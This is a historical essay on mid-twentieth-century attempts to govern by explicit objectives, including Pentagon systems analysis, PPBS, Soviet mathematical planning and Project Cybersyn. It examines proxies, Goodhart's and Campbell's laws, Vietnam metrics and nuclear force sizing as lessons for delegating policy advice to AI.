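# Lessons from twentieth-century optimizing governance for delegating policy to AI

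## Four attempts to govern by explicit objectives

Optimizing governance means governing by stating an objective, measuring how far each option would advance it, and computing the best option. Governments had long kept statistics and drawn up plans, but between about 1950 and 1975, new mathematics and electronic computers led officials in the United States, the Soviet Union and Chile to attempt all three steps. Their best-known programs were systems analysis in the US Department of Defense, the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) in American civilian agencies, Soviet mathematical planning, and Project Cybersyn in Chile. Like these programs, the AI systems that now advise governments can rank policies only after somebody has specified what counts as a good outcome.

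### Objective, constraint and proxy

Suppose a county can afford one more ambulance and must decide where to station it. Of every 100 emergency calls, 80 come from the town, where help takes 9 minutes to arrive, and 20 come from outlying villages, where it takes 30. Stationing the new ambulance in the town would cut the town's time to 7 minutes, while stationing it in the villages would cut theirs to 20.

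The county tells its planners to minimize average response time. That average is the objective function, the quantity that planners try to maximize or minimize and use to rank options. The budget for a single vehicle is a constraint, a limit that any acceptable plan must respect. A village station gives an average of 11.2 minutes and a town station 11.6, so the villages get the ambulance. If the county instead judged the service by the share of calls reached within 8 minutes, the town would get it, because the town station would reach 80 calls in 100 within that time and the village station would reach none. The ranking would reverse even though the roads, the patients and the ambulance were the same.

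Real services have to balance several such figures. *Reorganization of an Emergency Medical System in a Mixed Urban-Rural Area* simulates Slovak ambulances and tracks the average response time, the share of calls reached within 15 minutes, the share of the most serious cases reached within 8 minutes, and the vehicles' workload and mileage. Someone still has to choose which of these to improve and which only to keep within bounds.

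Short response times are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that planners cannot measure directly, here the lives and health that the service protects. The proxy is well founded. The model in *Timing is survival* gives a patient in cardiac arrest a 47.7 percent chance of survival in the Norwegian city of Bergen, where an ambulance takes about 10 minutes, and 9.2 percent in the island municipality of Lurøy, where it takes nearly 33. British officials made a similar argument for their target of 8 minutes for life-threatening calls. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, they expected it to save as many as 1,800 heart attack patients under 75 each year.

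Yet *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus* points out that cardiac arrests, the cases for which the 8-minute limit makes most sense, account for under 5 percent of ambulance work. The average also has a subtler fault, which is that it counts every minute saved equally. In the Norwegian model, a minute saved in Bergen adds 3.5 percentage points to a patient's chances, while on the same curve a minute saved in Lurøy adds less than one. Whether Lurøy's islanders should therefore wait longer is a question about fairness, and a county that simply adopts the average settles it without considering it.

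### The four programs

When Robert McNamara became US secretary of defense in 1961, the armed services largely planned and budgeted separately, one year at a time. McNamara wanted the secretary's office to choose among explicit alternatives based on the national interest, instead of settling budgets by compromise between the services. His office used systems analysis, which compares the costs and effects of alternative ways to reach a stated objective. Researchers had developed the method at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. According to GAO's *Performance Budgeting*, a 1997 history by the audit office of the US Congress, the Pentagon's effort involved several hundred analysts and more than ten years of preparatory work with contractors. The effort also produced a plan that projected forces and spending five years ahead. The Pentagon still uses a descendant of this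 budgeting system.

President Lyndon Johnson extended PPBS to the rest of the government. PPBS groups spending by objective and plans it several years ahead, whereas an ordinary budget lists what each office will buy. At a White House breakfast on August 25, 1965, Johnson gave the system five tasks: to identify national goals precisely, pick out the most urgent, find the cheapest effective means to them, project costs beyond the next year, and measure what programs achieved (*Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*, 1965). The Bureau of the Budget required 22 departments and agencies to adopt PPBS and encouraged 17 smaller ones to do so. *PPBS comes to Washington* (Held, 1966) reported that they first used it for their spending plans in May 1966. The government formally dropped the civilian version in 1971, according to GAO "with remarkably little comment".

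Soviet mathematical planning began with a problem in plywood production. In 1938 engineers asked the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to divide different materials among cutting machines of different productivity. His answer became linear programming, a method for maximizing a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Kantorovich came to believe that the same mathematics could guide the national economy. *In the service of plenty*, a history of his career, describes how he took this proposal to the state planning committee, Gosplan, where a senior official said in 1944 that it could not be used in the committee's work. After Stalin's death the Academy of Sciences sponsored the idea, setting up a laboratory for it in 1958 and a large institute, the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, in 1963.

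In a 1961 collection, "Cybernetics in the Service of Communism", other Soviet scientists proposed a countrywide network of computer centers that would process economic data and suggest improvements, according to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. The most ambitious version was OGAS, the All-State Automated System, which the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov presented to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, on October 1, 1970. The Politburo neither fully rejected nor approved it, according to Danny Reviews' review of Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*. The state never built the network as Glushkov designed it.

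Project Cybersyn was the shortest-lived of the four. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in Chile's State Development Corporation, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer. The elected socialist government of Salvador Allende was taking over industry faster than it could learn to manage it. By the end of that year it had moved 68 of the country's most important industries into the public sector. Beer's field was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. As Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*, Beer and a Chilean team set out to link the state's factories to one computer by telex, so that officials would hear of trouble within days instead of months. The coup of September 11, 1973, ended both the government and the project.

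All four attempts rested on the belief that officials would choose better if they made their aims explicit and gathered the relevant figures in one place. Civilian PPBS copied the Pentagon, and Soviet advocates of linear programming cited its growing popularity in the United States. The programs' aims were less uniform. Systems analysts and Soviet planners sought the most effect from given resources, or the lowest cost for a given effect. Beer wanted stability. Chilean specialists were to study each enterprise and set an acceptable range for each of its indicators, and the software would flag significant changes so that the center could attend to the factories in greatest need and leave the others alone. Allende's ministers, however, wanted more output to win what they called a "battle of production", so the government was trying to maximize a quantity even though its control system was not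 designed to do so.

The four sponsors also had very unequal power. McNamara ran the department whose budget the analysts studied. The Soviet mathematicians worked in an academy, while the planning committee that could have used their results kept its own methods. OGAS is an extreme case because the network never ran. We can learn a good deal from it about how a bureaucracy responds to a proposed national optimizer, but nothing about how one performs.

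### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two observations from the end of this period now dominate discussion of targets, and both began more modestly than their fame suggests.

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, hoping to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, summed this up: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode, Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The familiar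 version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997.

The original evidence for Goodhart's law is weaker than the law's reputation suggests. Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock, the property boom and bust, or the sharp swings in interest rates of 1973 and 1974 could have upset the statistical relationship. *The long road to 1981*, a study of official papers on British money supply targets, also finds that the government cared little about monetary control until 1974 and began to take targets seriously only from 1975. If so, British officials had made only limited efforts to control the money supply before the relationship broke down. The comparison between countries, in which the chosen measures fared worst, is stronger evidence.

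The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programs. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the indicator will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these pessimistic laws, offered them "at least for the U.S. scene", and described the evidence as mostly anecdotal.

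In one of Campbell's anecdotes, people trusted Chicago's census figures but not its vote counts, even though the vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and money had long depended on votes, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until recently. In another, police forces were judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers didn't record complaints until they had solved them. Others treated burglars more leniently for confessing to additional break-ins, including some that one researcher believed the burglars had not committed.

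The police example shows why Goodhart's law and Campbell's law are worth distinguishing. Goodhart's law describes a relationship that stops holding and so misleads the official who relies on it. Campbell's law also includes damage to the underlying activity. The clearance rate became a poor guide to police work, and justice got worse as well.

The four programs overlap with the examples used to illustrate both laws, which complicates using either law to interpret them. Campbell's examples include body counts in McNamara's Vietnam War, police evaluations in the spirit of PPBS, and Soviet factories that chased production targets. Economic historians have since used the Soviet case in the same way. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, for example, calls Soviet production statistics a strong illustration of Goodhart's law. Because these episodes helped to suggest Campbell's law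 or became standard illustrations of Goodhart's, they cannot also count as independent tests.

### Three degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting another party frame, recommend or make a decision. A county that asks a consultant to list possible sites for an ambulance station has delegated the framing of its options. If the consultant also names the best site, the county has delegated the recommendation, even though its council still votes. If software dispatches the nearest ambulance and no person approves the order, the county has delegated the decision.

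The designers of the four programs kept to the first two degrees, at least on paper. Johnson told the cabinet in 1965, "No system, no matter how refined, can make decisions for you." After ten years in the federal budget office, Havens likewise wrote in *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977) that PPBS existed to supply information and that the decisions remained political. The Soviet network would have suggested ways to make the economy work better, and Cybersyn's software was meant to direct officials' attention. None of the four programs put a calculated national plan into effect without an official's approval.

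The analysts knew that framing is less harmless than it can look. RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* ranks asking fruitful questions and devising the alternatives well above the calculation that follows, and observes that analysts tend to forget this because the calculation takes up most of their time. A minister who chooses freely among three options still cannot choose a fourth that nobody drew up. Recommending comes close to deciding whenever the official who signs has no time or means to check the advice. The record of the four programs is therefore mainly evidence about framing and recommending, and offers at best analogies for machines that decide.

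### Limits of the evidence

Four cases are a small sample, and they are not all independent, because the second was an export of the first. Two of them ended too early to show what they would have become with practice. Civilian PPBS was abandoned six years after it was announced, and Cybersyn lasted about two years.

They are also famous, which is why they appear in this comparison, and attempts that promise a lot and end dramatically are more likely to become famous. GAO's history covers three other American attempts to tie budgets to results, and one of them went fairly well. In 1949 a commission under former president Herbert Hoover recommended that the federal budget show activities and accomplishments instead of lists of employees and purchases. Before the 1951 budget, fewer than 45 percent of accounts broke their spending down by activity. From that budget on, all of them did, and the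 categories were still in use nearly half a century later. Few people outside public administration have heard of this reform. A selection that included more like it might make explicit objectives look more useful.

The governments also left no comparable part of themselves unreformed to serve as a control. Officials under PPBS had this problem on a small scale with Upward Bound, a program to raise the skills and motivation of high school pupils from poor families. They could not separate its effect from everything else in the pupils' lives. The same problem arises in judging how PPBS affected the quality of federal decisions, because there is only one federal government to observe.

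## Choosing what to maximize: systems analysis in the Pentagon

RAND economists used the term "criterion problem" for the difficulty of choosing the test by which to compare alternatives. The best-known treatment is Hitch and McKean's *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960). Charles Hitch headed RAND's economics department, and in 1961 McNamara made him comptroller of the Pentagon, where he had to deal with the problem he had warned about.

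### The criterion problem

A defense department exists to provide security, which has no unit of measurement. *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's*, a study paper for Congress, called American defense objectives "multiple" and said they "partially conflict". Analysts therefore work with proxies, such as targets destroyed or cargo delivered.

Two kinds of test are sound in principle. Analysts can fix the budget and look for the greatest effect, or fix the effect and look for the lowest cost. McNamara preferred the second. Analysts can't look for the greatest effect at the lowest cost, because the lowest cost is zero, which buys nothing. People who notice this often use a ratio instead, such as damage per dollar, but Hitch and McKean warned against that too.

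Suppose a small bomber force costs $10 million and can destroy 10 targets, while a large one costs $100 million and can destroy 60. The small force destroys one target per million dollars and the large force only 0.6, so the ratio of targets destroyed to cost favors the small force. But if the country needs to destroy 50 targets, the small force is inadequate. Buying ten small forces would not help, because each would attack the same 10 easy targets near the border. A ratio is a safe guide when both options cost the same, or when doubling the money always doubles the effect. Otherwise it tends to favor options small enough to do only the easiest part of the job.

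Hitch was equally concerned about suboptimization, which means finding the best choice for one part of a system by a criterion that may not serve the whole. Some suboptimization is unavoidable. Hitch and McKean divided the economics of defense into three levels: how much the nation has available to spend, what share goes to security, and how efficiently the military uses that share. Almost every real study covers only a small part of the third level, so analysts have to choose a local test consistent with the higher-level aims.

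Hitch's 1953 article *Sub-optimization in Operations Problems* used wartime convoys as its example. Naval analysts had found that submarines sank about as many merchant ships from a large convoy as from a small one, and that a large convoy's bigger escort sank more submarines. If the test is submarines sunk per merchant ship lost, convoys should be as large as possible. But ships wait longer for a large convoy to assemble and crowd the port when they arrive together, so the same fleet carries less cargo in a year. The navy's exchange ratio did not account for cargo delivered, which was the Allies' purpose in crossing the Atlantic.

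### Two RAND studies of bombers

RAND had learned about choosing criteria from its first large systems analysis. The Air Force wanted to know what kind of bomber to build for an atomic campaign against the Soviet Union, and a team under the mathematician Edwin Paxson reported in 1950. The team described hypothetical aircraft by their speed, range, altitude and size. It combined these designs with different numbers of planes and bombs, estimates of Soviet air defenses, and the cost of buying and operating each force. Paxson ranked the combinations by the damage each would do relative to its cost.

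The highest-scoring plan was a large fleet of fairly slow, inexpensive turboprops, many of them flying as decoys to overwhelm the defenses. Air Force officers disliked this answer and wanted fast jets, which the Air Force kept buying. But they also had a serious objection to the test. It counted the cost of aircraft without adequately valuing crews, so a plan that sacrificed many cheap planes could beat one that brought more people home. RAND's economists criticized the criterion as well.

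The second study began in 1951 with a narrower request from the Air Force, which asked RAND how to choose and build bomber bases overseas. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, compared four ways of operating medium-range bombers: from overseas bases, from intermediate bases farther from the Soviet Union, from the United States with refueling in the air, and from the United States with refueling at bases abroad. His team calculated each base's distance from the targets, the best points of entry into Soviet airspace, its own supplies, and the airfields the Soviet Union could use to attack it.

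The usual test was the cost of reaching a given set of targets, and overseas bases did well on it because short flights are cheap. Wohlstetter asked instead what it would cost to destroy the targets with the bombers that survived a Soviet surprise attack. Overseas bases then did worse, because the Soviets could easily reach them and destroy much of the force on the ground with a small number of atomic bombs. The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refueling.

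Wohlstetter and his colleagues gave more than 90 briefings, and in 1953 the Air Force accepted their main recommendation. It is unclear how much credit they deserve, since the Air Force was already extending its bombers' range by refueling them in flight. Analysts kept asking the new question after the decision about bases. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, his public argument, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Wohlstetter wrote that deterrence was far from automatic and that its requirements were especially stringent for forces "based close to the enemy". RAND's 1959 *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* considered missiles in hardened shelters, on barges, on submarines and on the move over land.

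This change of criterion could reverse a ranking. A table in the 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compared the ten-year cost of Minuteman II missiles, which sat in fixed silos, with that of submarine-launched Polaris A-3 missiles. Per thousand pounds of payload in the inventory, Minuteman cost $4.5 million and Polaris $14.2 million. Counting only payload that was on alert and would work, the figures were $6.2 million and $31.8 million. But after a heavy Soviet attack, each surviving thousand pounds of Minuteman payload would have cost $62 million, while the Polaris figure stayed at $31.8 million.

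These are ratios, but they do little harm here because the planners wanted the cheapest way to get a given amount of surviving payload. The comparison is weak because it depends on a forecast of the attack. The two missiles cost the same per unit of surviving payload when about one in five alert Minuteman missiles survives, and under the lighter attack in the same table about nine in ten would. McNamara recommended keeping both kinds, which was sensible because nobody could know how heavy the attack would be.

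### From bargaining to explicit choice

Alain Enthoven, a young RAND economist, ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office under McNamara, and K. Wayne Smith worked there with him. Their 1971 account of those years became the standard defense of the method. The Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Enthoven later taught, lists its six basic ideas. Three sum up McNamara's changes: explicit criteria of national interest, a choice among explicit alternatives, and a multiyear plan. The other three are that officials should consider needs and costs together, the secretary should have his own active analytic staff, and the analysis should be open to everyone involved.

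None of these six ideas requires a computer. Only the first concerns the objective, and the other five make it harder to hide an objective. *How much is enough?*, by Enthoven and Smith, makes a strong case that the old arrangement hid a good deal. Before 1961 the Army prepared for a long war and the Air Force for a short nuclear one. The Army could therefore stock supplies for a campaign in which the Air Force had not planned to carry or support its troops. Each plan might have been reasonable by its own test, but together they made a poor defense, an example of suboptimization across a whole department.

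Their work on Europe is the best example of what an independent staff could do. Western officials commonly believed that the Soviet Union had 175 divisions and that NATO could not resist them without nuclear weapons. Enthoven's analysts asked how the Soviet army could fill 175 divisions when the American army, with about half as many soldiers, filled only 16. They found that many of the Soviet divisions were severely undermanned, and that even the full ones were much smaller than American divisions. The American services had little reason to look closely, since the large number helped the Air Force argue for bombs and the Army argue for more men.

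James Forrestal, an able administrator, had argued for rivalry between the services before McNamara arrived. *A History of Thought in Defense Acquisition* (Lofgren, 2017) recounts that Forrestal, then under secretary of the Navy, told Congress in 1944 that some duplication between the services had been "extremely wise". He believed that the United States would not have had dive bombers without competition between Army and Navy aircraft. The savings from merging offices are easy to count, but no account records the loss of what Forrestal called "vitality and initiative". Explicit comparison can help officials choose well among existing options, but rivalry can create new ones, as Forrestal believed it had with the dive bomber.

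### Assured destruction

The analysts' most famous criterion was for deciding how many nuclear weapons the United States should buy. If the objective were to destroy as much of the enemy as possible, buying more weapons would always be better. McNamara needed a stopping point, and he found it by asking how much destruction would be enough to deter a Soviet attack.

According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, officials settled on the ability to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, even after a Soviet first strike. McNamara then published estimates, reprinted in the Natural Resources Defense Council's *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, of what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet cities. The table below uses the version that assumes little protection from fallout, and the deaths per additional warhead are calculated from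 his totals.

| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Deaths per additional warhead | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 250,000 | 50% |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 210,000 | 65% |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 110,000 | 74% |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 65,000 | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 38,000 | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 23,000 | 80% |

The first warheads would hit the largest cities, and later ones would hit smaller and smaller places. McNamara pointed out that beyond about 850 warheads, the targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Doubling the force from 400 to 800 would destroy only 3 percent more of Soviet industry. The same table shows that a ratio would have been a bad guide, since a planner who maximized deaths per warhead would buy very few warheads, perhaps a single one for Moscow.

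McNamara's staff treated 400 warheads as the point where the damage curve bends. The bend is easy to see for industry but much less clear for deaths. Going from 200 to 400 warheads kills 22 million more people, and going from 400 to 800 kills another 26 million. Each extra warhead kills fewer people than the last, but the number of deaths added by each doubling does not fall until after 800. Diminishing returns alone therefore could not justify stopping at 400, and McNamara also had to decide first that killing a quarter of the population was enough.

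McNamara knew that the basis for that judgment was weak. In a 1962 memorandum to President Kennedy (copy in the National Security Archive), he wrote that the question of how much destruction was necessary "cannot be answered precisely". He thought it "reasonable to assume" that losing 25 percent of its people and more than two-thirds of its industry would finish the Soviet Union as a national society. The later standard required destroying only half of industry, which 100 warheads could do, so the population figure almost entirely determined how many warheads were needed. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged that the standard was the secretary's judgment, which the president and Congress had accepted.

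The estimates also changed with the assumptions behind them. Enthoven and Smith's own figures, as the State Department reports them, put deaths at 15 percent for 100 warheads and 21 percent for 200, compared with 11 and 19 percent in the table above. If the Soviet Union built fallout shelters nationwide, 400 warheads would kill 21 percent of the population instead of 28, and meeting the 25 percent requirement would take well over 400. According to a critique published by Brookings (2012), this method answered the question of how much is enough with "apparent mathematical precision". The criticism is fair, because the analysts could calculate blast damage quite well but had no comparable calculation of what would frighten the Soviet leadership.

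Yet the number was useful because it could end an argument over how many weapons were enough. McNamara had turned an objective into a constraint, so once the force could meet the standard, the ability to destroy more had no value. He told Kennedy that any additional offensive weapons would have to be justified by how far they limited damage to the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* quotes William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's strategists, as saying in 1996 that the doctrine was mainly "a device to try to fend off the Air Force". The limit was still generous because, according to the same article, McNamara's staff wanted bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver 400 megatons on their own, which tripled the requirement.

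McNamara presented assured destruction to Johnson as a concept around which "we design our forces", though people often mistake it for a plan to fight a war by bombing cities. The operational war plan was a separate document, which assigned many of its weapons to Soviet military targets. Buying enough warheads to destroy a quarter of a population does not commit anyone to using them that way, but a public that heard only that figure could easily assume it did.

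The assured destruction criterion also obscured the value of defending cities, because it gave no credit for saving American lives. In late 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged Johnson to begin building a missile defense for 25 American cities, at a cost of $10 billion over ten years. They argued that such defenses might save 30 to 50 million American lives in a nuclear war. McNamara had a second objective, which he called damage limiting, but he thought the Soviet Union would answer a large defense with more missiles. His analysts found that deaths on both sides would be very high with no defense, with 25 cities defended or with 52. The chiefs and McNamara disagreed partly over which lives to count and partly over how the Soviet Union would react, and calculation could help with only the second disagreement.

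### The officers' objections and the TFX

Many officers resented the newcomers, whom the press called the Whiz Kids. American Heritage attributes some of the hostility to the analysts' youth and "occasional lack of tact". Enthoven reportedly told an Air Force general that the two of them had fought the same number of nuclear wars. The remark was rude but had some merit, because combat experience lends weight to an officer's views on infantry tactics, whereas nobody had experienced an exchange of hydrogen bombs.

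The officers' more substantial complaint was that analysts favored whatever they could quantify. An analyst can put dollars, payload and range in a table, but under pressure may leave out morale, a pilot's confidence in his aircraft and a weapon's possible usefulness in an unforeseen war, or give them only token weight, because they are hard to quantify. Acquisition Talk's *Who should make multi-billion dollar decisions?* adds that senior officials who come and go cannot make good use of highly aggregated forecasts, because they lack the technical background behind the figures. The analysts replied that a decision maker who relies on experience also weighs morale against money but doesn't show how. An explicit estimate at least gives an opponent something to correct. This helps only if the opponent also has analysts, and in time the services hired their own.

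The most bitter dispute of the period was over the TFX, a fighter-bomber later called the F-111. In 1961 McNamara directed the Air Force and the Navy to develop a single aircraft, expecting to save about $1 billion. The Air Force wanted a plane that could fly low and fast over long distances, while the Navy wanted one that was light enough for aircraft carriers and could circle for hours and shoot down attackers. The military evaluators preferred Boeing's design, but in November 1962 McNamara's department chose General Dynamics' design, whose two versions had more parts in common. A Senate subcommittee then opened a long investigation. The Navy's version became too heavy, and Congress stopped funding it in 1968. The Air Force flew its version into the 1990s.

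Critics saw this as the purest example of the costing bias. An accountant can estimate the savings from shared parts in advance, but whether a plane suits a carrier deck becomes clear only once it is built. Defenders answered that TFX had not come out of systems analysis. McNamara told investigators that he had relied on his own rough judgment of the contractors' costs, and there was no formal study behind it. If so, the case is better evidence of the danger of letting one official overrule everybody than of the danger of explicit comparison. But the first of Enthoven and Smith's six ideas, that national interest should prevail over institutional compromise, was also the justification for that power, so the analysts cannot completely disown the episode.

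Supporters of the method have fared better than its critics in the later argument inside the Pentagon. In *Resource Allocation and Defense Planning in Retrospect and Prospect*, Wolf (1979) judged that Hitch and McKean's book had stood the test of time "remarkably well", despite some omissions. Wolf was himself a RAND economist, and RAND published his review.

### Vietnam: counting bodies and scoring hamlets

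The Vietnam War discredited McNamara's methods more than any aircraft did. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) describes the American objective as a stable noncommunist state that could survive without massive American help. Commanders translated this into a "crossover point", at which the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, would lose more people to death and desertion than they could recruit, and they counted the dead to measure progress toward it.

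Killing insurgents moved the war toward the crossover point, where enemy losses exceed replacements, only if the killing did not produce new recruits. The body count left out recruitment. It was also inaccurate because it mixed civilians with insurgents and units exaggerated it. The Army judged progress by bodies, days of large operations, ammunition fired and the ratio of American to enemy deaths. The Air Force counted sorties and bomb tonnage. Most of these figures measure effort, and they improve when a commander uses more firepower, whether or not the country becomes more stable.

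The body count gave soldiers a reason to treat a dead villager as a dead guerrilla. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether pressure for high body counts had encouraged troops to break the rules protecting civilians and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. This was not proof, but Dell and Querubin cite a study of Colombia which found that similar incentives led to the killing of civilians.

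The Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States and South Vietnam began in 1967, was a more careful measure. At first, American district advisers graded each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' impressions did not always match conditions, so the government hired a consulting firm to design an objective score. From July 1969, advisers answered 169 questions about security, politics and economic life in each hamlet, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade. They answered some questions monthly and others quarterly.

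The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started by treating the five grades as equally likely, then updated their probabilities with every answer using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It then converted the probabilities into a score, with 5 points for an A and 1 for an E. A hamlet with a 60 percent chance of being an A, 30 percent of being a B and 10 percent of being a C would score 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3, or 4.5, which the computer would round up to 5. If the chance of an A were 59 percent and the chance of a B were 31 percent, the score would be 4.49 and would be rounded down to 4. The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade.

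Much of this precision was arbitrary. The designers mailed officers a survey, which began "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor", to learn how likely each answer was in a hamlet of each grade. The replies varied widely, and the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

Air planners consulted the final grade, along with other information, when they allocated bombing missions. The rounding therefore created an accidental experiment, which Dell and Querubin reconstructed from old data tapes and documents they had found. They recalculated the unrounded scores, which the military had never printed, and compared hamlets just below a threshold with hamlets just above it. The two groups were nearly identical beforehand, but the lower grade led to more bombing. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes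 near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below the threshold. The average share was 28 percent.

Because only the rounding separated the two groups, later differences between them could show the effect of the bombing. Compared with no bombing, an average amount raised the probability that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, against a sample average of 38 percent. It raised the probability of an active Viet Cong political organization by 25 points and of an attack on local forces, officials or civilians by 9 points. It also weakened the South Vietnamese state, making local governments 25 points less likely to collect taxes systematically and reducing access to primary school by 16 points.

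The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The standard error on the estimate for guerrilla squads implies a range of about 5 to 49 points. The main check on the method is convincing, however. During a pilot in 1969, the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to planners, and falling below a threshold made no difference to bombing. The estimates apply to places that planners bombed because of a marginal grade, so they are weak evidence about strikes on well-identified targets. About four-fifths of the hamlets were also near the two upper thresholds, where security was already fairly good.

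The grade showed reasonably well where the insurgents were strong, and large changes in it followed changes on the ground. But its designers had not measured whether bombing would reduce insurgent strength. Bombing made hamlets less secure, which lowered their grades the next quarter and led to more bombing. This loop could run without anyone falsifying a report. Grades tended to decline over the period, which is hard to reconcile with the common charge that advisers simply inflated them.

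When critics blamed systems analysis for losing the Vietnam War, Enthoven and Smith replied that almost nobody had applied it to strategy there. The Systems Analysis Office sized forces and budgets, while the commanders and the White House chose how to fight. A creditable exception came in the spring of 1967, when General William Westmoreland wanted about 200,000 more troops. Enthoven's office studied combat records and concluded that the enemy usually decided when to fight. The insurgents could therefore hold their losses to a level they could replace, however many Americans arrived, and the crossover point would keep moving further away. Johnson approved a much smaller increase, but the strategy of attrition continued.

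Enthoven and Smith were defending their own office, and their reply covers strategy better than measurement. Dell and Querubin trace the war's unprecedented number of metrics to the outlook McNamara brought to the department, and his data systems informed decisions about where to send resources. The Pentagon brought the counting to Vietnam, but the part of the method Hitch and McKean had cared about most, comparing different ways to reach the objective by a test that served it, was mostly confined to Washington.

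The material for such a comparison was available during the war. The Marines, who commanded the northernmost region of South Vietnam, placed small units in villages and built schools and clinics, while the Army in the neighboring region relied on large raids and heavy firepower. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the boundary. On the Marines' side, the Viet Cong attacked less and were present in fewer hamlets, and residents had a better opinion of both the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. Other differences between the two services may explain part of the gap. Still, the study tested two strategies by their results, and it was published more than forty years after the last American troops left.

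## Budgeting by objective: how PPBS spread and why most agencies dropped it

When Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt PPBS in August 1965, the Pentagon's version still looked like a success, and few people yet blamed McNamara's methods for Vietnam. Departments that treated the sick, built dams or paid farmers now had to analyze their own programs as McNamara's analysts had analyzed missiles. The agencies produced the required documents for about five years, then most of them stopped, having changed few of their large spending decisions.

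### The yearly cycle

The Bureau of the Budget, which assembled the president's budget, built the system around four products. An agency began with a program structure, which sorted its activities by purpose. For each main purpose, it wrote a program memorandum in which it compared the alternatives by cost and effect and recommended one. It then tabulated the recommended programs in a program and financial plan, with their expected output and cost for the coming budget year and several years after it. Special studies, which could take many months, examined the hardest questions and supplied evidence for the memoranda. The agency was supposed to revise its plans each year in light of results.

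The financial plan was a table that showed at the start what a program would cost over several years. Without it, an agency could use the familiar trick of winning approval with a small first-year request and returning later with much larger bills that Congress found hard to refuse.

The simple arithmetic in special studies could hide a good deal of judgment, such as how long a project was assumed to last. *Planning-Programming-Budgeting Systems* (Weidenbaum, 1969), a set of teaching materials, reprints the Army's figures for a flood-control project in North Dakota that would cost $3.1 million. If the works lasted 50 years, each dollar of annual cost would bring $1.40 in benefits. If they lasted 100 years, it would bring $1.90, because the Army could spread the construction cost over a longer period and expected larger average benefits.

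### Sorting spending by purpose

The old defense budget listed Polaris submarines with the Marine Corps and aircraft carriers, because all of them belonged to the Navy, and land-based missiles with the Air Force's tactical aircraft. The new arrangement, as Weidenbaum laid it out, put Polaris, land-based missiles and long-range bombers together under strategic forces. An official reviewing the Navy's total would naturally ask whether the Navy was getting too much. Reviewing strategic forces would lead the official to ask whether another submarine was a better buy than another group of missiles, which was the question McNamara's staff wanted to answer.

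Civilian programs were even more scattered. The Public Interest's *Editors’ Note* (1967) put the number of federal agencies involved in education at 40. Weidenbaum regrouped the entire federal budget under national security, public welfare, economic development and general operations, and found that the government spent more on supporting farm prices than on all its programs for urban housing and development. It also paid for water projects that brought new land into cultivation while subsidizing farmers who already grew more than consumers would buy at current prices. Each department could defend its own part, and the contradiction became obvious only when somebody compared the two programs, which is the best argument for program budgeting.

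But many activities serve several purposes, and no rule determines which one to classify them under. Weidenbaum counted civilian space exploration as national security because it was a form of competition with the Soviet Union. The Budget Bureau's outline of a national transportation program grouped NASA's aircraft research with airline subsidies. Both choices were reasonable, but together they split NASA's work between two purposes and left nobody responsible for comparing the two parts.

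A school lunch is a simpler example. It feeds a poor child, may help the child learn, and uses up surplus crops. Suppose it costs a dollar. An agency could divide the dollar among nutrition, education and agriculture, but any division would be arbitrary, because giving up one of the three purposes would not save any money. It could count the full dollar under each heading, but then the program budget would add up to more than the government spends. If it picks a single heading, it also decides what the lunch is compared with. Under nutrition the alternatives are other ways of feeding children, under education they include more teachers, and under agriculture they include storing the crops. The official who draws up the program structure can thus influence the result before the analysts start work.

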